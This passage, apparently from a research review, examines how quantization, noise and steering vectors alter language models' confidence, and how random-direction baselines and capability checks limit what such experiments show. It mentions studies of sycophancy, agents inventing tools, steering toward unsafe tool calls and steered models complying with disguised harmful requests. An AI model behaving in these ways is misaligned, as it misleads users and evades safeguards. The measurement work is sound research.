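Random noise still approximates compression well for some purposes. Felicio found that, for a given KL divergence, standard compression methods moved the gap between the top two tokens 92 to 100 percent as much as random weight noise did. The damage from compression falls on predictable texts, but it doesn't seem to affect the model's choices in particular.

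### Uncertain answers change most

Quantization can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, which are now old. Quantization usually changed accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

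The two kinds of flip roughly canceled out because wrong answers were less stable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, one 4-bit method changed 5.0 percent of Llama 2 70B's correct answers and 13.2 percent of its incorrect ones. A small disturbance is more likely to overturn a small lead, and the model's preferred option had led by an average of 43 percentage points when it was wrong, compared with 76 when it was right.

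In newer studies, too, compression changed uncertain answers more often than confident ones. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantized versions of them. Quantization changed 10 to 21 percent of high-entropy answers but, on most tests, less than 2 percent of low-entropy ones. When the researchers trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers changed, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause of the changes and not just a sign of hard questions. In Khan and Tiwari's encoder, six kinds of compression changed an average of 23.4 percent of the least confident fifth of decisions and 2.6 percent of the most confident fifth.

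Shrinking all logit differences proportionally toward neutral would move the largest ones the most, but it wouldn't change which answer ranks first. The flips are what we'd expect if every answer were disturbed by about the same amount and only the close calls changed sides. Firm answers also look more stable than they are when measured in probabilities, because a shift in logits barely changes a probability near 0 or 100 percent.

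Ordinary rounding damage is not a very good explanation when a firm single-token answer reverses after mild quantization. It is a better explanation for long answers, where one uncertain word early on can change everything that follows. A flip is counted only when the model's first choice changes, so flips can't show whether firm answers became slightly less firm.

### Confidence after quantization

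*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) is often cited for the claim that quantization lowers confidence. Proskurina and colleagues rounded the weights of older models to 4 bits and tested them on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. In four models with about 7 billion parameters, the average probability given to the correct ending fell by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. But the models' confidence in whichever ending they chose hardly changed. It fell from 96.8 to 96.5 percent in LLaMA and rose very slightly in Mistral. Entropy increased significantly only in LLaMA. These results are clearer evidence that the models got worse at the task than that their answers flattened.

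*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) also finds limited changes overall, with 4-bit models slightly less confident in most cases. Exceptions included a 13 percent drop for Llama 2 7B on a toxicity test. In Hua and colleagues' data, some answers became more certain and others less, but the overall distribution of entropy stayed about the same.

The best evidence for flattening comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding*. They studied LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts with a blank response and fills in the words in any order. They rounded its weights and activations to 4 bits and ran the original and quantized models on identical inputs. Where the original model had some confidence in a word, the gap between the top two logits typically shrank by 26 percent, but the overall spread of the logits didn't change.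 They attribute the smaller gap to noise that lifts the strongest of many rivals, as in the example with 20 rivals.

Xu and colleagues also grouped the positions by the original model's confidence. The table gives the median for each group. The last column is the factor by which all logit differences would have to shrink to produce the new confidence.

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Equivalent shrinkage factor |
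|---|---|---|
| 12% | 11% | 0.99 |
| 42% | 34% | 0.88 |
| 68% | 56% | 0.86 |
| 85% | 73% | 0.84 |
| 94% | 87% | 0.84 |

The confident predictions lost more contrast, even after accounting for softmax compressing probabilities near 100 percent. Regression to the mean can't explain the whole pattern, because it should have raised the least confident group. The main weaknesses are that the top group had only 68 positions and that rounding activations is harsher than the weight-only quantization most other studies use. The predicted words mostly stayed the same. Even where only the original model was confident enough to write a word, the two models' predictions still matched 98 percent of the time.

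*HiFA4* (2026) reports a similar narrowing when a model's attention calculations use 4 bits. The top answer's lead shrank even on questions the model got right both with and without quantization.

Khan and Tiwari's results are a partial exception. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama had proposed, based on 16 language models, that quantization shrinks leads roughly in proportion to their size. When Khan and Tiwari tested this, the slope in Laya stayed between 0.95 and 1.01 from 8 bits down to 3, while the offset went from −0.02 to −1.23. They call this a shift rather than a shrinkage. But they always measured the lead of the option that the intact model preferred, so a negative offset weakens every preference, whichever option it favored. This still counts as flattening, although firm preferences don't lose more than weak ones.

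Quantization can also push a model's accuracy toward chance while making its individual answers more confident. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy fell from 49 percent with 16-bit weights to 35 percent at 4 bits and 25 percent at 3 bits. The average probability it gave its chosen letter was 68 percent at both 16 and 4 bits, and rose to 77 percent at 3 bits.

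When the researchers averaged the 3-bit model's probabilities over four orderings of the options, its confidence fell to 31 percent. This would happen if the model favored certain letters regardless of the answers beside them. Averaging over orderings is usually good practice, but here it makes a model that is confidently wrong look undecided.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues found in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* that a model's computations stay intact but become less precise at 4 bits, whereas at 2 bits they can break down. In Felicio's data, 2-bit rounding changed 94 to 100 percent of next-token choices. The disappearance of a behavior at 2 bits is therefore almost no evidence about whether the behavior was genuine.

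### Bias, toxicity and existing habits

Hua and colleagues found that when quantization significantly changed bias scores, the scores were about equally likely to rise or fall. If quantization generally pulled models toward neutral, we might expect scores to fall more often. Effects on particular groups could be large. The share of biased answers about men rose by 18.6 percentage points in one quantized model, and the share about short people fell by 14.1 points in another. Four-bit methods caused several times as many significant changes as 8-bit rounding.

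*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that quantization increased stereotyping and unfairness, reduced toxicity, and moved sentiment slightly from positive to neutral. The change in sentiment fits regression toward neutral, but the increase in stereotyping doesn't seem to.

The difference may partly depend on how a test defines an unbiased answer. Some tests count a model as unbiased if it gives a stereotype and its opposite equal probabilities, so flattening would improve its score. Others ask about an ambiguous situation and expect the reply "can't be determined". If a model normally gives this reply with near certainty, flattening would make it sometimes pick a stereotype and worsen its score. We can't infer the direction of drift from a bias score without knowing which kind of test produced it.

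Quantization can also strengthen a model's existing habits instead of making the model neutral. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) examined AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. When quantization overturned a close decision, the agent usually made a mistake that the original model had already made occasionally, and only 0.18 percent of the failures were new. A Gemma 4 model that sometimes invented tools that didn't exist did so more often after quantization.

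| Intervention | Measured effect on entropy | Direction of drift | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Changes in either direction, depending on the component; confidence fell sharply when Khan and Tiwari deleted top layers | Depends on the component and its replacement; near-proportional shrinkage in one encoder | Good for a few components and one encoder; no direct two-sided test found in chat models |
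| Noise | Rarely measured for individual answers | No clear pull in close calls; broken text or more refusals under strong noise | Good for changed tokens; weak for flattening |
| Quantization | Little change or a small rise at 4 bits in most studies; confidence can rise at 3 bits | Close calls flip both ways; firm predictions lost more contrast in LLaDA | Strong for flips in uncertain answers; moderate and mixed for flattening |

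## What does a random-direction baseline rule out?

A random-direction baseline can rule out the possibility that an effect comes merely from disturbing the model by a certain amount. The effect still may not come from what the steering vector means, because a meaningful vector may also disturb the model in ways that random ones don't. How much the baseline rules out depends on how strongly researchers apply the random directions, where they get them, and how many they try.

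### The basic control

The researcher repeats the intervention with random directions and keeps everything else the same. In the invented example about keeping promises, ablating an approval-seeking direction lowered a model's rating from 6 to 4. If random directions also lower it to about 4, disturbance is enough to explain the drop, and the researcher doesn't need to suppose that the 6 was performative. If the rating stays at 6 with random directions, the drop depends on something about the chosen direction.

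An early version of this control appears in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT, an older language model, relied on information such as parts of speech. They removed the directions that carried this information and compared the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) used a simple version of this baseline for steering. Their vectors made Qwen3-4B, a small open model, decline to answer questions more often or less often, while random vectors had no effect. This suggests that the content of the vectors mattered. The result is weaker evidence that the random vectors didn't change the model's preferences, because the researchers counted how often the model declined. It declined every harmful request without steering, and that rate could stay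 at 100 percent even if the logits changed a lot.

### Equal length is not equal disturbance

Many baselines give the random vectors the same length as the real one. Matching lengths doesn't make results comparable across layers, because activations grow longer with depth (Vu and Nguyen, 2025, *Angular Steering*). Raj therefore also reports the length of each steering vector as a fraction of the average activation length at that layer.

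Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's measurements showed that two vectors of equal length can have very different effects, even at the same layer. The problem is worse for ablation. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the residual stream vector, so removing it typically changes the vector by less than 2 percent of its length. A direction that the model uses heavily might have a cosine of 0.3 with the residual stream vector, and removing it would change the vector by 30 percent. A null result from ablating a single random direction therefore shows very little, because the ablation hardly disturbed the model.

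Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, match directions by off-target KL instead of length:

κ = average over neutral prompts *x* of KL( *p*(· | *x*) ‖ *p*_cv(· | *x*) )

Here *p* is the intact model's distribution over next tokens, and *p*_cv is its distribution after the researcher adds the vector *v* at strength *c*. The researcher chooses *c* separately for each direction so that κ, measured over 16 tokens, falls between 0.09 and 0.11. For scale, changing the probabilities of two tokens from 50/50 to 71/29 gives a KL divergence of about 0.1. The neutral prompts are unrelated to the behavior, and the search for *c* never uses the behavior scores, so the researcher can't use it to pick a strength that gives the desired result.

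The reason for matching on KL is easiest to see for small interventions, where

κ ≈ ½ *c*² · *v*ᵀ*Fv*

Δ*s* ≈ √(2κ) · (*v*·∇*s*) / √(*v*ᵀ*Fv*)

The Fisher information matrix *F* describes how strongly the model's output responds to a push in each direction, and ∇*s* is the direction that raises the behavior score *s* fastest. If κ is the same for every vector, the change in the score depends only on how well each vector's disturbance lines up with the behavior. If only the length is the same, a vector can also change the score more because the model is more sensitive to it in general. For example, if the real vector has four times the off-target KL of a random vector of equal length, matching on KL doubles the length of the random vector.

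The match holds only for the chosen prompts and number of tokens, and some directions can't be matched. Raj also matched on off-target KL, measured on 48 prompts about other behaviors, and accepted a random direction if its KL came within 10 percent of the real vector's. Over 99 percent of attempts met this criterion in three models, but only 82 percent did in Mistral 7B. The Mistral baseline therefore leaves out nearly a fifth of the random directions, which may differ from the ones it includes.

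### Where the random directions come from

Luo and colleagues also show how much the result depends on the kind of random direction. They made a steering vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. They added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, an open model, and measured the logit difference between two answers on 128 questions. The vector raised this difference by an average of 4.23. They then tried 320 directions from each of three families, all matched on off-target KL:

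- Isotropic directions are equally likely to point anywhere in activation space.
- PCA directions are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most.
- Sign-randomized directions use the same pairs of examples as the real vector, which is the average difference between a positive and a negative example. A coin flip for each pair decides which example to subtract from the other. Raj calls these label-shuffled directions.

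| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws that beat the real vector | Corrected p-value | Spread of cosines with the real vector (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.34 |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.58 |

With a threshold of 0.01, the real vector beat the isotropic and PCA directions but not the sign-randomized ones, so a test against isotropic directions alone would have looked like a clear success.

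However, isotropic directions also raised the logit difference, by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real vector's effect. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so the average would have been close to zero if the model had responded in proportion to each push. Even directions that pointed slightly away from the real vector raised the difference by about 1.1. Disturbance alone therefore seems to shift these answers. This shift would be regression toward neutral if the model initially favored the sycophantic answers, and a general push toward the other answers if it didn't. Disturbance can't fully explain the real vector's effect, because the reversed vector lowered the logit difference by 3.90.

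Beating isotropic directions is also fairly easy, because they barely overlap with the real vector. When Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 directions by their cosine with it, those with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73 percent of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85 percent. Many directions would therefore pass the isotropic test without being very close to the real one. KL matching may partly explain this. If the model is less sensitive to the unrelated part of a direction, matching the KL requires a longer vector, which also enlarges the part it shares with the real one. The three families differ in other ways too, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of the cosine.

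### Why shuffled vectors resemble the real one

Flipping the signs at random does not remove only the concept, because the concept shrinks no faster than the rest of the vector.

Suppose the difference between the examples in each pair has a part of length 3 along a direction that all pairs share and a part of length 4 along a direction specific to that pair. If we add up 100 of these differences, always subtracting in the same order, the shared parts add up to a length of 300. The pair-specific parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 40, so the total points almost exactly along the shared direction.

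If we flip the signs at random, the shared parts also mostly cancel, leaving about 30, while the individual parts still leave about 40. The total has a length of about 50, so its cosine with the shared direction is typically around 0.6 or −0.6. Collecting more examples doesn't solve the problem, because with 10,000 pairs the 30 and the 40 would both be ten times larger and the cosine would stay the same.

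Luo and colleagues give a general formula for the spread of these cosines:

*A* = rms(*d*ᵢ·*u*) / rms(|*d*ᵢ|)

where *d*ᵢ is the difference for pair *i*, *u* is the direction of the real vector, and rms is the root mean square, a kind of average. In the example, *A* is 3/5. For the sycophancy vector, the formula predicts a spread of 0.61, and the measured spread was 0.58. In simulations for 21 combinations of examples and layer, all from two related series of Qwen models, the spread was never below 0.44.

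A quarter of the sign-randomized vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector. The four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were nearly copies of it. That the real vector didn't beat the sign-randomized vectors is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a specific effect. Luo and colleagues still count this as a failure, because they had fixed the test in advance and the overlap doesn't invalidate the p-value. They recommend publishing the cosines alongside the p-value, which requires no more model runs.

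A vector can beat shuffled vectors. Using a slightly different sign-flipping method, Luo and colleagues found that a vector for continuing English text in French beat all three families in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It also passed a stricter test based on the questions where each vector worked worst. The sycophancy vector failed that test against every family, and on at least seven of the 128 questions it moved the answer at least 1.5 logits in the wrong direction.

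### Vectors for unrelated concepts

Researchers can also steer with a vector for a different concept. If they build it the same way as the real vector, it probably lies in a part of activation space that the model uses. It also doesn't have to contain the concept under study.

A steering vector can also pick up unintended content from the examples used to make it. In the examples for the sycophancy vector, the positive answer always began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes", so the vector may partly push the model to say "No". Isotropic random directions have no consistent push toward "No", so outperforming them doesn't rule out this explanation. A better comparison would be a vector for another concept, made from examples with the same pattern of "No" and "Yes".

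It is hard to know whether a baseline concept is unrelated to the one being tested. Itai and colleagues made separate vectors for declining a question because it was ambiguous, because it concerned something the model couldn't know, or because it was harmful. Steering with a vector for one reason also changed how often the model declined for the others. A researcher who used the ambiguity vector as an unrelated baseline for the harm vector might have wrongly concluded that the harm vector only disturbed the model, because the two vectors share a component.

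Choosing a vector with a low cosine doesn't reliably avoid this. In 1,176 measurements, Raj steered one behavior and checked whether another changed. The correlation between the cosine of the two behaviors' vectors and the change was only 0.29. For absolute values, it was 0.04, so a small cosine was almost no guarantee of a small side effect.

### How many directions are enough?

Luo and colleagues calculate the p-value for each family as

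*p* = (1 + number of random directions that do at least as well as the real vector) / (1 + number of random directions)

With 100 directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. They apply the Holm correction for multiple tests, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by 3 and so raises this minimum to 3/101, or about 0.03. Their first round used 100 directions per family, so it couldn't have met the threshold of 0.01 however specific the vector was. With 320 directions, the corrected minimum is 3/321, or 0.0093, which the vector reached against the isotropic and PCA families. If even one random direction in either family had beaten the vector, the result for that family would have missed the threshold.

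Raj used 20 directions per family for each setting, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, before any correction. Raj therefore treats the comparisons for individual settings as descriptive. With only one random direction, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2.

Testing more prompts doesn't make up for testing few directions, because it only measures the effects of those directions more precisely, and they may be unusual. In the sycophancy audit, isotropic directions raised the logit difference by 1.12 on average, but one in twenty raised it by more than 2.35. A researcher who tested only one of those would estimate the effect of a random disturbance at more than twice the average.

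### Results side by side

Published baselines give quite different results, partly because they use different kinds of directions. Raj tested steering vectors for seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results cover 109 settings of layer and strength. Raj applied the controls at the same settings, on questions that weren't used to choose those settings.

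*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) uses function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads while a model performs a task from examples. The prompts paired English words with scrambled Spanish translations for Llama-3.1-8B, and present-tense verbs with scrambled past tenses for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper measures how much a vector boosted the right answer, on a scale where 1 is the improvement from copying in activations from an unscrambled prompt at every later layer.

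*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) steered OLMo-3.1-32B along a direction associated with events that change the relationships between characters while the model wrote stories. It measured the share of such events in 100 stories per condition. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) steered large models toward unsafe tool calls with vectors carried over from smaller models, and compared these vectors with three random directions and with vectors from shuffled labels.

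| Source and measure | Real vector | Random directions | Other comparison directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: logit difference, Qwen3-14B | +4.23 | +1.12 on average | 95th percentiles of 3.84 (PCA) and 4.12 (shuffled) |
| Raj: intended change in probability, four models | +0.124 | About 0 | About 0 on average (shuffled) |
| Shih and colleagues: effect on the right answer, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | −0.32 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
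| Shih and colleagues: effect on the right answer, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| Jung and colleagues: share of relationship events at the two highest strengths, steering away from them | −24.4 and −32.7 points | −6.6 and −7.8 points | None |
| Bonás and colleagues: rate of unsafe tool calls, Llama-3.1-70B | +27.5 points | At most 1.6 points in either direction | +46.5 points (shuffled) |

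Raj's zero averages for shuffled vectors are less informative than they seem. Shuffled vectors point toward the real vector about as often as away from it, so their effects should cancel out on average even if individual effects are strong. In Llama 3.1, the real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile for shuffled vectors in only 53 percent of settings, while it exceeded the same percentile for random vectors of equal length in 91 percent.

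The averages could also hide regression toward neutral. Suppose every random vector raises the probability of a sycophantic answer from 20 to 25 percent. Under Raj's measure, this is a gain of 5 points when the aim is to increase sycophancy and a loss of 5 points when the aim is to reduce it. The average over both aims is zero, even though every random vector moved the answers toward even odds.

The results for the real vectors are much harder to explain by flattening. At the middle of Raj's three limits on capability loss, the vectors reliably moved the behavior as intended in 48 of the 56 combinations of model, behavior and intended direction. They therefore moved the behavior both up and down in at least 20 of the 28 pairs of model and behavior, and flattening could explain only one of the two movements in each pair.

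The Qwen result from Shih and colleagues shows why a random direction can be too weak a baseline. The function vector had an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for the random direction. That comparison alone would suggest that the function vector is specific to its task, but three other directions of the same length worked at least as well. Two of them came from activations on the same task, so their success is unsurprising. The third was a function vector for a different task, and it had the largest effect, at 0.67. In Llama, the vector for a different task had almost no effect, and the random direction made the right answer less likely.

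This doesn't establish a general difference between Qwen and Llama, because Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer in each, chosen for their strong steering effects. The vectors were also much longer than the typical difference between activations on scrambled and correct prompts, by a factor of 77 in Qwen and 26 in Llama. The vectors had almost no effect when Shih and colleagues shortened them to match that difference.

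The story experiment most resembles the case where an apparently strong behavior fades. Steering away from relationship events lowered their share by 24.4 points at the second-highest strength, but a random direction lowered it by 6.6. If that direction is typical, about a quarter of the drop had nothing to do with relationships. Steering toward relationship events looks stronger against the same baseline, because it raised their share by 17.1 points compared with no steering and by 23.7 points compared with the random direction. But Jung and colleagues tried only one random direction, so we don't know how typical it is.

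### A chosen vector may flatten answers more than random ones do

A random-direction baseline shows only what random disturbances do, even with hundreds of directions matched on off-target KL. The chosen vector is a different disturbance and may weaken the model's preferences more than any of the random ones.

This could happen because later layers often correct random disturbances, and models tend to be somewhat more sensitive to meaningful directions. Researchers also tend to choose the layer and strength at which the real vector changes behavior most. If they test random directions only at that setting, they may be comparing the real vector at its most disruptive with random directions that might have done more damage at another layer or strength.

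A steering vector can also encode confidence along with its intended concept. G. and Lindsey found that steering chat models toward an internal representation of surprise made their output less certain. A random direction will rarely overlap much with such a representation, but a steering vector might. If the approval-seeking examples in the invented experiment were also more emphatic than their paired examples, the resulting direction would partly represent emphasis, and ablating it could soften every strong answer, including sincere ones.

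Matching on off-target KL doesn't prevent this, because two vectors could have the same off-target KL even if one flattens the answer probabilities and the other makes the model more confident. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, a change to 59 and 41 percent has a KL divergence of about 0.1, and so does a change to 93.5 and 6.5 percent. The KL is also matched on neutral prompts, where the model may have no firm preference to lose.

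These experiments measured how far a particular behavior moved, not how much contrast the answers lost, so it is an open question how often chosen vectors flatten answers more than random ones do. But the possibility that some do limits what even a very good baseline can establish. Suppose ablating the approval-seeking direction lowers the rating from 6 to 4, and none of 320 well-matched random directions lowers it below 5.5. Random disturbance would then be a poor explanation for the drop. But the model might still need the approval-seeking direction to hold any firm view, in which case ablating it would also raise the ratings of statements the model had firmly rejected.

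## What does a capability check rule out?

A capability check can rule out that an intervention broke the model. If the altered model still answers ordinary questions about as well as before, garbled text and lost knowledge are unlikely to explain a change in its behavior. But the check can miss a loss of confidence, and it covers only the abilities that researchers choose to test.

Suppose the model whose rating for keeping promises fell from 6 to 4 also failed at simple arithmetic after the ablation. The drop would then be weak evidence about its view of promises. If the model still did arithmetic as well as before, the drop would be stronger evidence, though it could still be a result of flattening.

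### The usual checks

Most researchers measure accuracy on a benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, or GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Others measure perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing evenly among ten options for each token. To check coherence, researchers usually have another language model grade the responses. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to rate each response from 0 to 2 on fluency and, separately, on whether it addresses the instruction. Some researchers also report the share of valid answers.

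Some interventions obviously damage the model. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that one feature-steering method lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 66 to 46 percent and its coherence rating from 4.62 to 2.24. If an extreme behavior faded in that model, damage would be a natural explanation.

Many studies do little to check capabilities. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, list twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Five included a check of coherence, three included a check of benchmark performance, and four included neither. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, complained that many studies ignored losses in performance or used measurements that understated them.

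A check is also less informative if its prompts differ from those in the main experiment. Yang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with vectors made from average differences between activations. The vectors raised the prominence of the target concepts by 0.31 points on a two-point scale, both in English and four other languages. But fluency fell by 0.26 points in English and by 0.58 points in the other languages. A researcher who studied the behavior in Korean but checked fluency in English would have missed more than half of the loss of fluency.

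The unaltered model also has to score well enough for a loss to show. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, Gemma-2-2B scored zero on GSM8K before any steering, mostly because it didn't follow the required answer format, so steering couldn't have lowered its score. They therefore also graded the answers more leniently, and the steered and unsteered models still did about equally well.

### Accuracy can miss flattening

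Suppose a model answers a four-option question with logits of 4 for the right answer and 1, 0 and 0 for the others. An intervention then halves every logit.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 92% | 67% |
| Top choice | Right | Right |
| Accuracy, scored by top choice | 100% | 100% |
| Entropy | 0.5 bits | 1.4 bits |
| Log-likelihood of the right answer | −0.08 | −0.40 |

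Halving the logits makes the model much less confident, but it doesn't change the order of the answers, so the model's top choice stays the same on every benchmark question. Mixing in an even spread of random answers wouldn't change the order either. A model can therefore be flattened a lot and still get a perfect score on a capability check that counts only the top choice.

Entropy shows the change directly. Log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, also gets worse, as does perplexity, which is calculated from log-likelihoods. But both would also get worse if the model had forgotten the answer. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that compressed models can keep their perplexity while losing other abilities, so perplexity can't replace the other checks.

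The result also depends on how researchers score accuracy. If they sample answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, the model in the example will be right 92 percent of the time before the intervention and 67 percent afterwards. Researchers can therefore detect flattening with sampled accuracy, but they can't distinguish it from lost knowledge.

Halving a model's logits can improve or worsen its calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right. Suppose halving them lowers the model's confidence on a set of questions from 92 to 67 percent. If the model gets 92 percent of those questions right, it starts out well calibrated and becomes underconfident by 25 points. If it gets only 67 percent right, it starts out overconfident and becomes perfectly calibrated. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the confidence that models state in words.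 Suppressing a direction associated with overconfidence improved calibration up to a moderate strength, after which calibration usually stopped improving or got worse. Better calibration after an intervention is therefore no evidence that the intervention left confidence unchanged.

The example is extreme, since real interventions usually change some top choices too. In compressed and otherwise disturbed models, Felicio compared the share of top tokens that changed with total variation, the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others. The two were nearly equal, with a typical ratio of 1.05. In the example, the ratio is zero because 25 percent of the probability moves but no top choice changes. Pure flattening therefore seems unusual in compressed models. However, Felicio didn't test steering vectors. Accuracy can also fail to reveal changed answers, as it did with quantization.

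### How much loss is acceptable?

Raj's capability check set a limit on accuracy loss. For each of four models and seven behaviors, Raj looked for the steering strength that moved the behavior most in each direction while staying within that limit on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. A strength was acceptable only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy was within the limit on all three tests. Raj then froze the layer and strength and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if the behavior still reliably moved in the intended direction and accuracy still met the limit.

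| Permitted loss of accuracy | Settings with a usable strength, out of 56 | Settings that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the tightest accuracy limit, the behavioral effect replicated in 23 of the 24 settings, but only 9 met the limit again. Some of these failures are probably due to regression to the mean, since Raj had selected settings that met the limit.

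Chance can also make a harmless intervention fail the check. Suppose steering changes 2.5 percent of answers from right to wrong and the same share from wrong to right. On 1,500 questions, the number Raj used for MMLU and HellaSwag, the change in accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the lower end of the confidence interval would be about 1 point below the measured change. An intervention with no average effect on accuracy would therefore miss a 1-point budget about half the time on a single benchmark. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate may partly reflect this kind of uncertainty.

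Raj requires evidence that any loss of capability is small. Goyal and Daumé instead looked for statistically significant losses, and found almost none on general benchmarks. But in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MMLU accuracy fell by 7 points with one steering method and by 8 with another. Neither drop was significant with 500 questions, yet both would have failed even Raj's 5-point budget. "No significant loss of capability" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

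Raj's budget misses flattening because it counts right answers, while the behavior score uses probabilities. If a model assigns 92 percent probability to one of two answers, halving the logit difference lowers this to 77 percent. Raj's method would record a behavioral change of 15 points and no loss of capability. Flattening can't explain most of Raj's two-way results, but it could inflate individual effects that move toward even odds.

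### Losses outside the tested abilities

A model can also stay within its budget and get worse at something else. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two tasks that weren't used to choose them. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.63 percent, and GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points. The GSM8K figure is rough because Raj used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 settings.

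Flattening alone can't explain the drop in math accuracy. Raj had the models always write their most likely token, so halving the final logits would have left every answer unchanged. Accuracy more likely fell because math problems take many steps, and one mistake can ruin the answer. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it will solve 82 percent of problems. At 98 percent per step, it will solve only 67 percent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions that take one step would hardly change.

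Free-form writing revealed other problems. In 12 of 288 comparisons, at least one response was still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit. Steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a 0-to-4 scale. If the vector's content had caused the change, the two directions should have had opposite effects, so the increase looks more like a small side effect of disturbing the model.

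### Side effects that general benchmarks miss

In 2024, Anthropic ran an influential early check on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that is now old. Anthropic steered 29 features related to social bias and politics at strengths from −20 to 20, and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge. For all 29 features, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5, which Anthropic called the "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside that range.

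The political neutrality feature discussed earlier moved anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 percent, and Anthropic observed this shift within the sweet spot. Anthropic also estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, which can detect flattening. If a general loss of contrast had brought the political answers all the way to even odds, it would probably have brought MMLU accuracy close to chance too. General flattening is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the feature could still have weakened preferences on political questions in particular.

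But the features had unintended effects even where accuracy was good. Within the same range, turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the score for age bias by 13 percent. An anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for a feature about immigration itself. MMLU and PubMedQA couldn't have revealed these changes because they test knowledge.

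Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for such side effects much more widely. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters using five methods, for purposes such as reducing hallucination and bias, and measured the results on 18 datasets. Before testing, they discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Reasoning ability was mostly preserved, but social behaviors, such as flattery and the tendency to prolong a conversation, got worse by up to 76 percent. Without the KL limit, side effects often more than doubled, so the limit reduced them but fell far short of preventing them.

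Their political results show why the direction of a side effect matters. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 25 percent to the right in one case and 28 percent to the left in another. Language models tend to lean left on this test. If these models did too, regression toward neutral could explain the move right but not the move left. A reasoning benchmark wouldn't help us choose between explanations in either case.

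Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things an intervention should preserve. "General specificity" means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities. "Control specificity" means preserving closely related behavior, and "robust specificity" means preserving that behavior even under unusual or adversarial prompts. They applied these tests to steering against over-refusal, where a model rejects harmless requests, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Only one of the 20 combinations of model and method caused a significant loss in general ability, lowering a Qwen model's MMLU accuracy from 62 to 33 percent. Steering also mostly preserved refusals of plainly harmful requests, but the steered models complied more often when adversarial prompts disguised such requests.

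The same pattern appeared in a second case, unrelated to refusals. Steering models to rely on information in the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned in training did not lower their benchmark scores, and they still answered correctly when the prompt contained no such information. But irrelevant or misleading information in the prompt swayed them more. A model might therefore drop an extreme answer because it has become more sensitive to a hint in the wording, and neither a general benchmark nor a simple control question would reveal this.

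### Lost capability doesn't prove that an effect was unspecific

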